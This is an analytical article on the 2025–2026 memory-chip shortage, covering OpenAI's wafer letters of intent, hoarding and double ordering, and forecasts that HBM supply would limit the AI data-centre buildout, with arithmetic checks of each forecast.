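| World DRAM capacity | 2.07 million | 43% |
| Samsung and SK hynix together, all DRAM | about 1.3 million | 69% |
| World HBM production | about 450,000 | 200% |
| SK hynix's HBM capacity | about 160,000 | 560% |

The second row uses Burch's figures for February 2026. The third row is based on a statement by Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK hynix's parent group, that 900,000 wafers was about double the world's monthly HBM production. The last row is from TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output*.

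The division is correct, but it compares possible demand in 2029 with capacity from about 2025. If the industry's capacity grew by 10% a year for four years, it would reach about 3 million wafers a month, and OpenAI's share would be 30%.

OpenAI's share of the world's wafers could also be larger than its share of output. The Korean press expected much of its demand to be for HBM, which needs three wafers to hold as many bits as one wafer of DDR5. If all 900,000 of OpenAI's wafers were HBM, they would hold as many bits as 300,000 wafers of DDR5. OpenAI would then get about a fifth of the world's bits if all other wafers were used for ordinary DRAM.

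Burch checked the number by estimating how much memory Stargate would need. A 10-gigawatt Stargate would hold about 3 million of Nvidia's GB200 boards, and the memory on each board uses about half a wafer. Burch puts the total at 3 million wafers, less than 30% of the 10.8 million that Samsung and SK hynix would produce in a year at 900,000 a month. But that total counts the two accelerators on each board twice. Three million boards at half a wafer each need 1.5 million wafers, or 14% of the year's production.

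At 900,000 wafers a month, production would supply enough memory for about 72 gigawatts of such data centres a year. Later accelerators carry more memory than the GB200, and data centres also need memory in other machines, but these differences would close only part of the gap.

An early estimate of the deal's value also implies a much smaller quantity. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung and SK Secure a Solid "Cash Cow" Despite Economic Slowdown* put the new demand at up to 100 trillion won over four years, or about $70 billion. By Burch's estimates, a wafer yields about 2,400 GB of ordinary DRAM, worth around $11,000 at September's contract price. At that price, $70 billion would buy about 130,000 wafers a month for four years, a seventh of the headline number.

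The letters were not purchases, so OpenAI could not corner the memory market with them. This weakens Burch's suggestion that OpenAI may have been buying more memory than it needed so that people could not run AI models on their own devices.

### What OpenAI had bought by late 2026

OpenAI used a great deal of memory, most of it inside Nvidia accelerators. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Lightcap Sees Memory Shortage as Bottleneck Risk for AI* (2026) describes OpenAI and other firms taking a growing share of memory production through these accelerators. OpenAI bought most of its accelerators indirectly. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in December 2025 that OpenAI's purchases went through cloud partners such as Microsoft and Oracle.

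Nvidia also had a letter of intent with OpenAI, for direct sales, and it had not yet become a contract either. Kress said Nvidia had excluded this deal from its sales outlook of roughly $500 billion.

OpenAI's clearest direct link with a memory maker is through its first chip, Jalapeño, which it developed with the chip designer Broadcom and unveiled in June 2026. Samsung planned to supply up to 800 million gigabits of HBM4 for the chip in the second half of 2026, according to a Korean newspaper report relayed in Reuters' *Samsung to Supply HBM4 Chips for OpenAI's Custom Processor Project* (2026). TrendForce noted that this would make OpenAI Samsung's third-largest HBM4 customer, after Nvidia and AMD.

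Those 800 million gigabits equal 100 million gigabytes. Burch's estimates imply that a wafer yields roughly 1,300 GB of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. At that rate, Samsung would need about 78,000 wafers, or 13,000 a month for six months, which is 1.4% of the 900,000 a month in the letters. If HBM4 took twice as many wafers per bit, the share would be about 3%.

In July 2026 the South Korean government held a summit in San Francisco, where Korean and American companies announced chip deals worth $950 billion. Altman attended, but OpenAI was not a party to any of the six agreements listed in *San Francisco AI investment initiative* (Seo, 2026, in Korean). Kim Yong-beom, the adviser who had talked of 900,000 wafers the year before, described the deals with Nvidia, Broadcom and others as long-term purchase contracts that gave Korean firms definite advance orders (Song, 2026, *Samsung and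 SK's chip alliance with Big Tech*, in Korean). Some of the memory Broadcom buys may end up in OpenAI's chips.

Altman returned to South Korea at the end of October 2026 and met executives of both memory makers. Neither company announced a new supply deal, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) describes the 900,000 wafers as a production target that was never a binding order. Thirteen months after signing the letters, the companies had announced no purchase contract based on them.

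### Whether the letters caused the price rise

The letters could still have raised prices by frightening other buyers. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* argues that they did. In this account, memory makers and their customers treated the letters as firm demand, Micron gave up Crucial, and other makers tightened supply.

The timing partly fits, since the largest price rises came in the two months after the signing. Buyers who believed that one company had claimed 40% of the world's DRAM had good reason to sign contracts quickly. But SanDisk and Micron had already raised prices in September, and suppliers' stocks had been shrinking since late 2024. The letters took no wafers off the market in 2025. Micron had not signed one, and when it closed Crucial, it cited demand from data centres in general.

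Events in 2026 weaken the argument further. In March, OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand their Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts. Memory makers' shares fell by about a fifth that month. Kotaku quoted a commentator who blamed the fall on the discovery that Altman had signed only letters of intent, but the Korean press had called them letters of intent the day after the signing.

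The letters probably made the panic of autumn 2025 worse, but the shortage would have come without them. In late October 2026, after belief in OpenAI's order had faded, SK hynix said its customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. Demand should have dropped by then if that belief had been sustaining it.

### AI demand and slow supply

The amount of memory that AI companies were actually buying mattered much more. If the world was using about 450,000 wafers a month for HBM, as Chey's remark implies, then at the three-to-one ratio the lost output was equivalent to 300,000 DDR5 wafers a month, or about a seventh of the world's DRAM capacity. This loss had built up over several years, and falling demand for phones and PCs had hidden it for part of that time.

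AI servers also need a lot of ordinary DRAM. A GB200 board has 384 GB of HBM on its two accelerators, and its main processor has up to 480 GB of LPDDR5X, a low-power DRAM also used in phones. Burch estimates that the LPDDR5X takes up 40% of the board's wafer area. Each new AI server therefore left less ordinary memory for other buyers, both because manufacturers diverted wafers to HBM and because the server itself used ordinary DRAM.

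Other demand rose at the same time. Companies were replacing old servers and PCs, and phones were selling better than expected. Many of these machines use older types of memory that chipmakers had decided to stop making. Samsung told customers in May 2024 that it would stop making one kind of DDR4 in 2025, and in June 2025 Micron gave notice that it would end DDR4 shipments within six to nine months. China's CXMT, whose cheap chips had helped push the Korean makers out of that market, also stopped most DDR4 production, according to one of Reuters' sources. Samsung later extended its production.

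This explains why even obsolete memory became expensive, but it was a minor cause of the wider shortage. Tech Wire Asia cites an estimate that DDR4 would be short by around 50,000 wafers at the end of 2025, while the world can make about 2 million wafers of DRAM a month.

Supply could not keep up with demand because chipmakers had invested little after the 2022–2023 slump. Samsung and SK hynix were expanding, but Reuters reported that new factories for ordinary chips would not open until 2027 or 2028. Even during the shortage, a memory executive said that makers were wary of overbuilding. According to Burch, a smaller obstacle was that Korean companies, fearing American retaliation, had stopped selling used machines to budget manufacturers and left them in storage.

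When supply is fixed, a modest shortfall can raise prices sharply because buyers have no substitute. A phone maker cannot sell a phone that is missing a memory chip, so it will pay far more for the chip than it used to. Chey said some customers might be unable to do business if SK hynix did not supply them. Rich customers such as the hyperscalers could outbid nearly everyone, leaving smaller buyers to compete for the rest.

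### Hoarding and double ordering

Buyers ordered more than they needed because they feared going without. By November Asus had about four months of stock, including memory, and was among the computer makers said to be "aggressively stockpiling". A customer asked Winbond, a small Taiwanese memory maker, for a six-year supply agreement. A trader in Beijing had put aside 20,000 DDR4 units to sell later at a higher price. Shops in Akihabara limited how many drives and modules each person could buy.

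A Californian firm that sells memory from scrapped servers told Reuters that its monthly sales had risen from $500,000 to between $800,000 and $900,000 since September. Contract prices of new DDR5 modules had risen by 30% to 60% over much the same period, so higher prices, rather than a rush to buy, could account for most of the increase.

Stockpiling adds to demand only while the stockpile is growing. Suppose every buyer normally keeps two months' supply of memory and increases that to four months' supply over six months. During that time they buy eight months' worth, a third more than they use. Their purchases then return to the normal rate, or fall below it if they run their stocks down. Hoarding on this scale could explain a sharp jump in prices for a quarter or two, but it could not by itself keep memory scarce for more than a year.

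Double ordering means ordering more than one needs, often from several suppliers, in the expectation that only some will arrive. A server maker that needs 100,000 modules and expects to receive half of its order will order 200,000. If its competitors do the same, the memory makers receive orders for twice the real demand. Once supply improves, the buyers cancel the excess. Real demand was even harder to judge from the hyperscalers' open-ended orders in October, because a customer that orders everything Micron can make gives no indication of how much it needs.

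It is hard to tell how much of the demand in autumn 2025 was of this kind, because buyers do not usually publish their memory stocks. Suppliers' inventories fell from late 2024 to July 2025, which suggests that consumption, or at least ordinary purchasing, had exceeded production before buyers panicked. Double ordering also became riskier as buyers moved to long-term agreements, since orders are harder to cancel under agreements that include a duty to buy. TrendForce's Ellie Wang said in November that "everyone" was negotiating agreements for 2026, or for 2026 and 2027 together.

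SK hynix's statement that customers wanted twice its output is good evidence that the shortage continued into late 2026, but a poor measure of how large the shortage was. Customers who expect to get half of what they ask for would ask for twice what they need, so their requests could total double SK hynix's output even if it could meet all their real needs.

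## Early 2026: predictions that memory would limit the AI buildout

From January 2026, forecasters increasingly argued that the shortage would hold back AI as well as phones and laptops. Some expected memory to stay expensive, others expected a lack of HBM to limit how many accelerators the industry could make, and a few thought AI would improve more slowly.

Each of these claims can be true without the others, though people often treated them as one. AI companies may pay very high prices for memory and still get all they need, because phone makers buy less. A shortage of HBM may limit the number of accelerators while AI keeps improving, because researchers learn to do more with each chip.

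Predicting high prices was the safest of the three. On 6 February, Patel, Wang and Xie of SemiAnalysis wrote in *Memory Mania* (2026) that memory prices were doubling again and were not close to their peak. But high prices would not necessarily hurt AI much. Oxford Economics predicted in *Global memory chip shortages continue to weigh on supply chains* (2026), a January briefing, that the shortage would do most harm to makers of electronics, electrical machinery and cars, while strong demand for AI and higher profit margins would partly shield IT services.

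### Alderson's 15 gigawatts

Martin Alderson, a software engineer, went further in a January blog post called "The Coming AI Compute Crunch", arguing that critics of wasteful AI spending were worrying about the wrong problem. Companies could announce $500 billion of data centres, but they could not build them and get them running that fast. Developers could partly make up for scarce grid electricity by installing gas turbines. The memory shortage was harder to get round, because accelerators from Nvidia, AMD and Google all need HBM and new memory factories take years to build.

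His main number came from a note by the investment bank Macquarie, which said that the current supply of DRAM would support only 15 gigawatts (GW) of AI infrastructure. Alderson did not explain how Macquarie had arrived at it. His own calculation started from the 15 GW and worked out how many people it could serve:

1. The industry installs 7.5 GW in 2026 and another 7.5 GW in 2027.
2. Each 7.5 GW powers about 2 million of Nvidia's GB200s.
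3. Those GB200s produce around 500 million tokens a second with leading models.
4. That is enough for about 30 million heavy users of AI agents, each using a million tokens a day.

Capacity of 500 million tokens a second would serve 43 million such users if it ran at full load around the clock. Alderson used a lower number because providers need spare capacity for busy hours. He estimated that his own token use had grown 50-fold in about three years, and he thought more than 30 million people would soon use AI that heavily.

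He called this "napkin maths" and said the third step was hard to estimate. It also assumed that all the new hardware would run agents, with none left for training or making video. The first step is ambiguous because supply is a rate, and "current supply" could mean that one year's DRAM supports 15 GW. The limit for the two years would then be 30 GW, but Alderson spread 15 GW over both.

### Converting memory into gigawatts

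All forecasts of this kind rest on the same two steps, whether or not their authors spell them out:

accelerators made in a year = HBM supplied ÷ HBM per accelerator

power added in a year = accelerators × power per accelerator

Nvidia's B300, also called Blackwell Ultra, has 288 GB of HBM, and accelerators of the earlier GB200 generation have 186 GB each, according to the rack specifications in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

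Alderson's figures imply 3.75 kilowatts per GB200 board, or about 1.9 kilowatts for each of the board's two accelerators, including its share of the other equipment. Burch's figure of 3 million boards for a 10 GW Stargate implies about 1.7 kilowatts per accelerator.

The supply of HBM is much less certain. In July 2025, Goldman Sachs forecast a $45 billion HBM market for 2026 at $11.9 a gigabyte, which implies 3.8 billion GB. At 288 GB each, that would be enough for about 13 million accelerators, which would need about 25 GW of power.

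The table repeats the calculation with different amounts of memory per accelerator and different rates of supply growth, keeping power at 1.9 kilowatts. The 10% rate is the low end of a range for yearly growth in DRAM capacity, reported by a Taiwanese newspaper and relayed by TrendForce. The 48% rate is Goldman Sachs's upper figure for HBM growth in 2026. The last column shows a hypothetical accelerator with 50% more memory than a B300.

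| HBM supply | 186 GB each | 288 GB each | 432 GB each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion GB (2026) | 39 GW | 25 GW | 17 GW |
| 10% more (2027) | 43 GW | 28 GW | 18 GW |
| 48% more (2027) | 57 GW | 37 GW | 25 GW |

If memory makers produce 48% more HBM in a year but new chip designs put 50% more in each accelerator, the industry can add no more gigawatts than before.

Estimates of the starting supply vary even more. The same newspaper report, as relayed by TrendForce, puts AI's memory needs for 2026 at 2.8 billion GB, including some graphics memory: 1.5 billion for one group of uses, with a safety margin, 0.8 billion for private clouds and the Chinese market, and 0.5 billion for training new models. That would be enough for about 18 GW of B300s. Chey's remark about world HBM production implies 450,000 wafers a month, or 7 billion GB a year at Burch's 1,300 GB per wafer, which would be enough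 for 46 GW.

None of these estimates fits a limit of 7.5 GW a year. That much power would run about 4 million B300s, which together contain 1.1 billion GB of HBM, well under half the lowest supply estimate. If 15 GW was Macquarie's limit for a single year, the implied supply would be 2.3 billion GB, much closer to the estimates.

Sales also cast doubt on the lower limit. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had sold 3.4 million accelerators in GB200 and GB300 racks by the end of 2025. At 1.9 kilowatts each, they needed about 6.5 GW, and they made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. A limit of 7.5 GW for all AI chips in 2026 would have left little room for growth, although memory makers were expanding HBM output. Macquarie may have had a reason for its low figure that Alderson did not report. For example, Macquarie referred to DRAM in general, and AI servers need large amounts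 of ordinary DRAM as well as HBM.

Larger accelerators complicate the conversion from memory to gigawatts. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the International Energy Agency expects memory in the leading GPU systems to grow from less than 150 GB in 2023 to more than 1,000 GB by 2027. At 1,000 GB each, 3.8 billion GB would be enough for only 3.8 million accelerators. But a product that large combines several processor dies and draws more power. If its power rose in proportion to its memory, the total number of gigawatts would not change. That total depends on how much HBM designers provide for each kilowatt.

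### The IEA's limit of 25 GW a year

In an April 2026 report, the IEA, which advises governments on energy, wrote that packaging had constrained production of high-end chips in 2025, and that memory had become "a binding constraint" on AI servers in the second half of 2025 and early 2026. The IEA expected the HBM shortage to last until at least the end of 2027 because a new factory takes about two years to bring into operation.

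The IEA, citing unnamed analysts, reported that HBM production could support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. The calculation above gives the same figure, but this may be a coincidence, since the IEA did not show its working either. The IEA's figure is more than three times Alderson's yearly figure. Part of the difference could be in what each counts, because the IEA normally measures servers without their cooling, while "AI infrastructure" may mean whole data centres. However, cooling and similar equipment could not plausibly account for a threefold gap.

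The limit had little effect on the IEA's main forecast. The agency described 25 GW a year as broadly in line with the capacity additions it already expected, and it still predicted that data centres' electricity use would roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. In its "Lift-Off" scenario, where people adopt AI more quickly, electricity use now stayed closer to the main forecast for the next few years, partly because of the memory limit.

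Memory was only one of the IEA's reasons. Data centre developers were waiting two to three years for transformers, about five for gas turbines, and in many places five to ten for a grid connection. Local opposition and other obstacles had blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in one quarter of 2025.

The IEA's central forecast also assumed that accelerator shipments would grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, or about 17% a year. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has been growing 3.4-fold a year. For both rates to hold, each new accelerator would have to be nearly three times as powerful as the one sold a year earlier. If accelerators don't improve that fast, either shipments will grow faster than the IEA assumed or growth in computing capacity will slow sharply.

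Patel and Singh later cited the IEA's forecast as a strong signal that memory had become the binding constraint "both economically and technically". This combines the shortage with a separate problem, memory bandwidth, which would limit each accelerator's speed even if HBM were cheap and plentiful.

A Nikkei Asia forecast from the same month was more pessimistic. TechSpot's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* reports that analysts expected supply to cover only about 60% of HBM demand by the end of 2027. Manufacturers would have to raise output by about 12% a year for two years to close the gap, and the research firm Counterpoint expected them to fall short. These figures are inconsistent, because two years of 12% growth would raise output by about 25%, while closing the gap would take a 67% increase. The 12% probably refers to total memory output.

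### Signs of a shortage of computing

On his blog in March, Alderson wrote that "coming" had been the wrong word because the shortage had already started. Anthropic's service had been unreliable, and the company had reduced the default effort of one of its models and withdrawn some older models from its coding tool to free up capacity. He estimated that about 2 million people paid for that tool and its sister product for office work, or about 1% of a possible market of at least 200 million professionals and managers in rich countries.

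Alderson also restated the 15 GW figure as his own belief, now calling it a "hard cap" until 2027. The evidence in the post does not support a limit of that size or show that memory was the cause. An AI company may run short of computing because it underestimated its growth, which is the reason Anthropic's staff gave. Alderson thought most data centre delays came from some combination of shortages of power, chips, memory and construction workers.

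In April, Alderson predicted that compute shortages would define the next 18 to 24 months, or until late 2027 or early 2028. He cited figures from a GitHub executive which implied that the number of code changes developers saved would grow 14-fold in a year. He also reported that most GB200 installations were far behind schedule because the racks need liquid cooling and few people had experience installing it at that scale. This weakens his case about memory, because the accelerators in the delayed installations already had their HBM, and more HBM would not have brought them into service sooner.

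### Epoch AI's estimate of token supply and demand

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, published on 25 May, compared the number of tokens the world's accelerators could produce with the number that people might want.

Epoch AI simplified the question by assuming that every GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025 was running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. It also assumed that users had to receive at least 35 tokens a second.

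Epoch AI then worked out how long one rack of 72 GB200 accelerators takes to serve a batch of B users, each sending 8,000 tokens and getting 1,000 back:

arithmetic time = 1.5 × B milliseconds

memory time = 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Almost all of the 869 milliseconds is for reading the weights, and the part that grows with B is mostly for the KV caches. As in Erdil's formula, the longer of the memory and arithmetic times limits the rack's speed, because an operator can process new prompts while the rack reads memory for other users' answers. Above about 870 users, arithmetic takes longer than reading memory, and the rack cannot exceed about 670,000 tokens a second however many more users join. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at only 130 users.

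Epoch AI added the effect of speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together. It then adjusted its formula to match 111 benchmark runs on real machines. These suggested that systems reach about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. After the adjustment, one GB200 rack produced about 400,000 tokens a second. Over all the racks the totals were:

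| Tokens in each request | World output, tokens a second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 20 billion |
| 25,000 in, 1,000 out | 6 billion |
| 128,000 in, 1,000 out | 500 million |

Alderson estimated 500 million tokens a second from a slightly larger number of boards, which is close to the result for the longest requests. If agents sent shorter requests, the same hardware could serve many times the number of people he calculated.

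Epoch AI had no direct measure of demand, so it used several rough proxies. Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, most of them probably input. The newsletter Exponential View estimated that all providers together were processing about 5 billion a second. Both numbers had been growing about tenfold a year.

Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software engineers would need if they used AI as heavily as those at the largest technology companies. Meta's employees each averaged about a million output tokens a day. Apple reportedly let some engineers spend $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If that share of engineers matched the usage at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

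Epoch AI concluded that a crunch was probably near, because demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold. How near depends heavily on which estimates one takes. At those rates, demand gains on supply by a factor of about 2.9 each year, which gives these times until the engineers' demand alone would overtake supply:

| Tokens in each request | Low demand (200 million a second) | High demand (4 billion a second) |
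|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 | 10 months | already short |

These times leave out the other 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, as well as training and all other users. Including the extra capacity would delay the crunch, while including the extra demand would bring it forward. So the case for an early crunch depends mostly on agents that work with very long texts.

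Epoch AI did not model the supply of memory chips. It assumed that computing capacity would keep growing at its recent rate of 3.4 times a year, so a shortage of HBM would affect the result only by lowering that rate. If capacity doubled each year instead, the ratio of demand to supply would rise fivefold annually rather than 2.9-fold. The essay is good evidence that computing could become scarce, but its argument would apply equally well if packaging or electricity were the cause.

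Epoch AI also did not predict slower progress. It expected the price of tokens from the largest models to rise, and companies to keep those models for valuable work such as coding. It expected ordinary users to move to smaller models, which were improving fast enough to soon match the leading models of the time.

### What executives and investors said

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the clearest suggestion that memory was slowing AI itself. As Albergotti reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (2026), he said in January that shortages of parts such as HBM were limiting how fast the industry could expand. He expected the main problem to change: "Right now, it's memory chips, but it'll probably be something else tomorrow." He also blamed companies' growing secrecy about their research, and he thought slower progress might be a good thing.

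In February Hassabis told CNBC that a chip shortage could slow research because scientists need many chips to test new ideas, according to Business Insider's *Google Deepmind CEO says the memory shortage is creating an AI*. Google designs its own accelerators but depends on outside suppliers for key components. In January he had pointed out that companies must also divide their chips between training and serving users. When chips are scarce, a popular product can take capacity away from research. Hassabis did not say how many experiments DeepMind had put off, so his remarks do not show how much the shortage slowed progress.

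On 7 April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, discussed limits on the AI buildout in *The history and future of AI at Google, with Sundar Pichai*, an episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint. The host, John Collison, suggested that Google could not spend $400 billion that year even if it wanted to, because the memory and power did not exist. Google planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion. Pichai named the number of wafers entering production as a fundamental limit and permits for new data centres as another. He thought power would be easier to solve. He called memory one of the most critical components and saw no way for the leading producers to increase their capacity dramatically in the short term.

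In the Cheeky Pint conversation, the podcast's other host, the investor Elad Gil, also raised the possibility that if every large company gets roughly its share of a fixed supply, none can pull far ahead of the others. Pichai thought this was reasonable, at least for running models. A shortage could thus narrow the gap between companies without changing how fast the field advances.

Memory makers gave the most specific numbers, but they also had the most to gain from customers' fears of a shortage. In December 2025, Micron expected to meet only "half to two-thirds" of demand from key customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron outlines grim outlook for DRAM supply in first earnings call*. Some of that demand may have been double ordering. By May 2026, Semicon Leaders Asia's *Micron Technology Warns Global AI-Driven Memory Chip Shortage Could Extend Beyond 2026* had reported that Micron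 thought the shortage would probably outlast the year.

Gavin Baker of the hedge fund Atreides Management called DRAM the most critical bottleneck for AI. He expected 30% to 40% of hyperscalers' 2027 capital spending to go directly to DRAM, as TechNews' *SpaceX 投資明星：DRAM 將狂吸資料中心 3-4 成支出* (2026) reported on 30 June.

The IEA put the capital spending of five large technology companies at over $400 billion in 2025 and expected it to grow by 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. Even if that spending didn't grow in 2027, Baker's share of it would be $210 billion to $280 billion. By comparison, CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* cites a projection of just over $223 billion for sales of all kinds of memory to all customers in 2025. Since factories can increase output only slowly, most of the rise in memory spending would have to come from higher prices.

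High memory prices can also reduce the buildout even when there is enough HBM for every accelerator. Suppose higher prices raise memory from 10% to 35% of the cost of a data centre, while other costs stay the same. The data centre then costs 38% more, so a fixed budget builds 28% fewer. The hyperscalers' budgets were far from fixed in 2026, but a smaller company that could not raise more money would have had to build less.

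### Replies at the time

In the same interview, however, Pichai said the constraint "may be less severe than it appears", because wafers, permits, memory and capital all have to be available together. If permits delay a data centre by a year, the company needs the memory for it a year later. He also expected the shortage to push companies to make their systems 30 times as efficient.

Alderson was less hopeful about efficiency. In April he wrote that methods for compressing the KV cache, such as TurboQuant, would at best give the industry a little more time. If demand gains on supply by a factor of 2.9 a year, as Epoch AI's growth rates imply, doubling the output of every accelerator would delay the shortage by about eight months, and a 30-fold improvement would delay it by more than three years. But Epoch AI and the IEA noted that cheaper and better AI also attracts more use, which would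 shorten these delays.

Others doubted that AI companies could keep paying for the buildout. The IEA noted growing concern in stock and bond markets that spending on data centres was running ahead of income from AI. If investors had stopped lending, a lack of money would have limited the buildout instead of a lack of memory, and demand for HBM would have dropped.

### What would have shown the forecasts wrong

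Few of the forecasters said what would change their minds. Alderson said in March that he would be wrong if accelerators using SRAM instead of HBM became common, or if efficiency rose enormously. The tests below are based on each forecast's claims.

| Forecast, 2026 | Claim | Horizon | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, February | Memory prices are not close to their peak | No date in the claim | Prices level off or fall soon afterwards |
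| Alderson, January to April | DRAM supports about 15 GW of AI infrastructure | To the end of 2027 in the January version | Companies install well over 15 GW by then |
| IEA, April | HBM is short and allows at most 25 GW of AI servers a year | At least the end of 2027 | Shipments far exceed 25 GW in a year, or HBM becomes easy to buy |
| Pichai, April | Memory makers cannot raise capacity dramatically | The short term | Output of DRAM and HBM jumps within a year or so |
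| Epoch AI, May | Demand for tokens will probably outgrow supply | "Near" | Tokens from large models get cheaper and providers relax their usage limits |
| Baker, June | DRAM takes 30% to 40% of hyperscalers' capital spending | 2027 | The share stays well below 30% |
| Hassabis, January and February | Shortages limit how fast AI can scale | The present | Laboratories have all the chips they want and still advance no faster |

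The limits of 15 GW and 25 GW are the easiest to check, if one counts installed hardware rather than announced projects. A buildout that exceeded either limit would not prove that memory had been plentiful, since companies might have built more with a larger supply. Hassabis's claim is much harder to test, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced in 2026 with unlimited memory.

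## Spring 2026: data on which component limited AI chip production

Most forecasters in early 2026 assumed that HBM was the scarcest part of an accelerator. Epoch AI's estimates of component use, published that spring, made it possible to check this assumption. The four designers covered, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of HBM and packaging by value in 2025 but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers. Epoch AI concluded that HBM and packaging had been the main limits on AI chip production that year.

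These estimates are the most detailed public record of where the components went. But companies can buy nearly all of a component's supply even when it isn't scarce. By March 2026, analysts at SemiAnalysis thought processor wafers had become at least as tight a limit as memory.

### How the estimates work

Chip designers do not publish how many accelerators they make, so Epoch AI worked backwards from revenue. It divided each company's sales of AI chips by estimated prices, using assumptions about which models the company had sold. It then multiplied the number of chips by the components in each one. For HBM the formula is:

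HBM used, in dollars = chips × GB per chip × price per GB ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield is the fraction of finished packages that work. When a package fails, the manufacturer has to throw away the HBM inside it, so a low yield raises the amount needed.

The example of a million B300s helps explain why the shares differ so much. Suppose 95% of packages work and HBM costs $13 a gigabyte, roughly the 2025 price implied by Goldman Sachs's forecast. The memory then costs $3.9 billion, or 11% of the $35 billion HBM market in 2025. Each B300 has two processor dies about the size of an H100's, and a wafer yields around 28 working dies of that size. The million chips need about 75,000 wafers, or 2% of the world's advanced wafers in 2025.

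Epoch AI estimated the world supply of each component in a different way. The packaging total below is calculated from its year-end capacity figures.

| Component | How Epoch AI estimated supply | Total for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced processor wafers | TSMC's revenue from its 3- and 5-nanometre processes, divided by the price of a wafer and by TSMC's share of world capacity | 3.8 million wafers |
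| Packaging | Reports of TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity at the end of each year, with steady growth in between | about 645,000 wafers |
| HBM | A memory maker's HBM revenue divided by its market share, checked against estimates of the whole market | $35 billion |

TSMC earned $8 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At $20,000 each, that is 400,000 wafers. If TSMC has 90% of world capacity, the world total is about 445,000. SemiAnalysis separately estimated TSMC's shipments at 385,000.

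An accelerator sold in April contains parts made the previous winter. Epoch AI assumed that TSMC finishes the processor wafers ten weeks before the sale and starts packaging them eight weeks before. Epoch therefore counted two-thirds of the HBM and packaging for a quarter's chips in the previous quarter.

At the end of 2025, companies had not yet reported sales of many of the chips then in production, so Epoch AI had to estimate their number. For Nvidia, it started with the company's January 2026 inventory of $21.4 billion, which included parts, half-finished chips and finished ones. It divided this by the cost of making each chip, because accountants value inventory at cost. Google and Amazon's manufacturing partners hold such inventory for them, so Epoch AI extrapolated production of their chips from earlier growth and outside guidance.

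Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI ran the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing prices, yields, lags and other inputs at random from plausible ranges. It reported the median and the range that contained the middle 90% of results. This method, called Monte Carlo sampling, shows how uncertain the answer is if the ranges are right, but it cannot correct an assumption that is wrong in every run. In about 5% of runs, the four designers used more HBM in 2025 than the world supplied, which is impossible.

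Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, and Epoch AI put it at 69%. The largest disagreement was over packaging for Google's chips, where JPMorgan estimated 96,000 wafers and Epoch AI estimated 81,000, though JPMorgan's number may include chips that Broadcom designed for other customers. The agreement on packaging is weaker evidence than it seems, because few analysts publish capacity figures and Epoch AI used some of those figures to build its own totals.

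### Packaging first, then HBM

The component in shortest supply changed during the two years. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 at the end of 2025. Their share of it fell even though they were making more chips, while their share of HBM rose.

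| Quarter | Share of packaging capacity | Share of HBM sales |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| January to March 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| October to December 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Nvidia accounted for most of the change. Its HBM purchases nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, while the market doubled. Nvidia was selling more chips and putting more memory in each. The H100 has 80 GB of HBM, the later H200 has 141 GB and the B300 has 288 GB.

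The 97% figure for the last quarter is less certain than the annual figures. Epoch AI assumed that half of the parts Nvidia held for its GPUs in January 2026 were HBM, and that Nvidia had bought 70% of that HBM in the final quarter. Under Epoch AI's middle estimates, those purchases come to about $1 billion, or 9% of the quarter's HBM market. Nvidia's books also closed almost four weeks after the end of December, so Nvidia probably bought some of that memory in 2026.

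Epoch AI's quarterly dataset puts AI chips' share of 2025 supply at about 90% for HBM, 87% for packaging and 10% for advanced wafers, slightly lower than in Epoch's headline result. Both versions estimate that AI chips used about 400,000 advanced wafers, but the headline version assumed a longer lag of 16 weeks, so it compared that number with an earlier, smaller supply.

### Export controls and Chinese demand

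The United States restricted sales of HBM to China at the end of December 2024, and Chinese companies stocked up beforehand. Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that December, worth about $1.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Buyers other than the four American designers bought $2.65 billion of HBM that quarter and $940 million the next.

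The total HBM market shrank from $7.5 billion to $6.5 billion between those quarters. If the four designers had bought as much as before, their share would still have risen from about 65% to 75%, which is half of the increase. The other half came from larger purchases.

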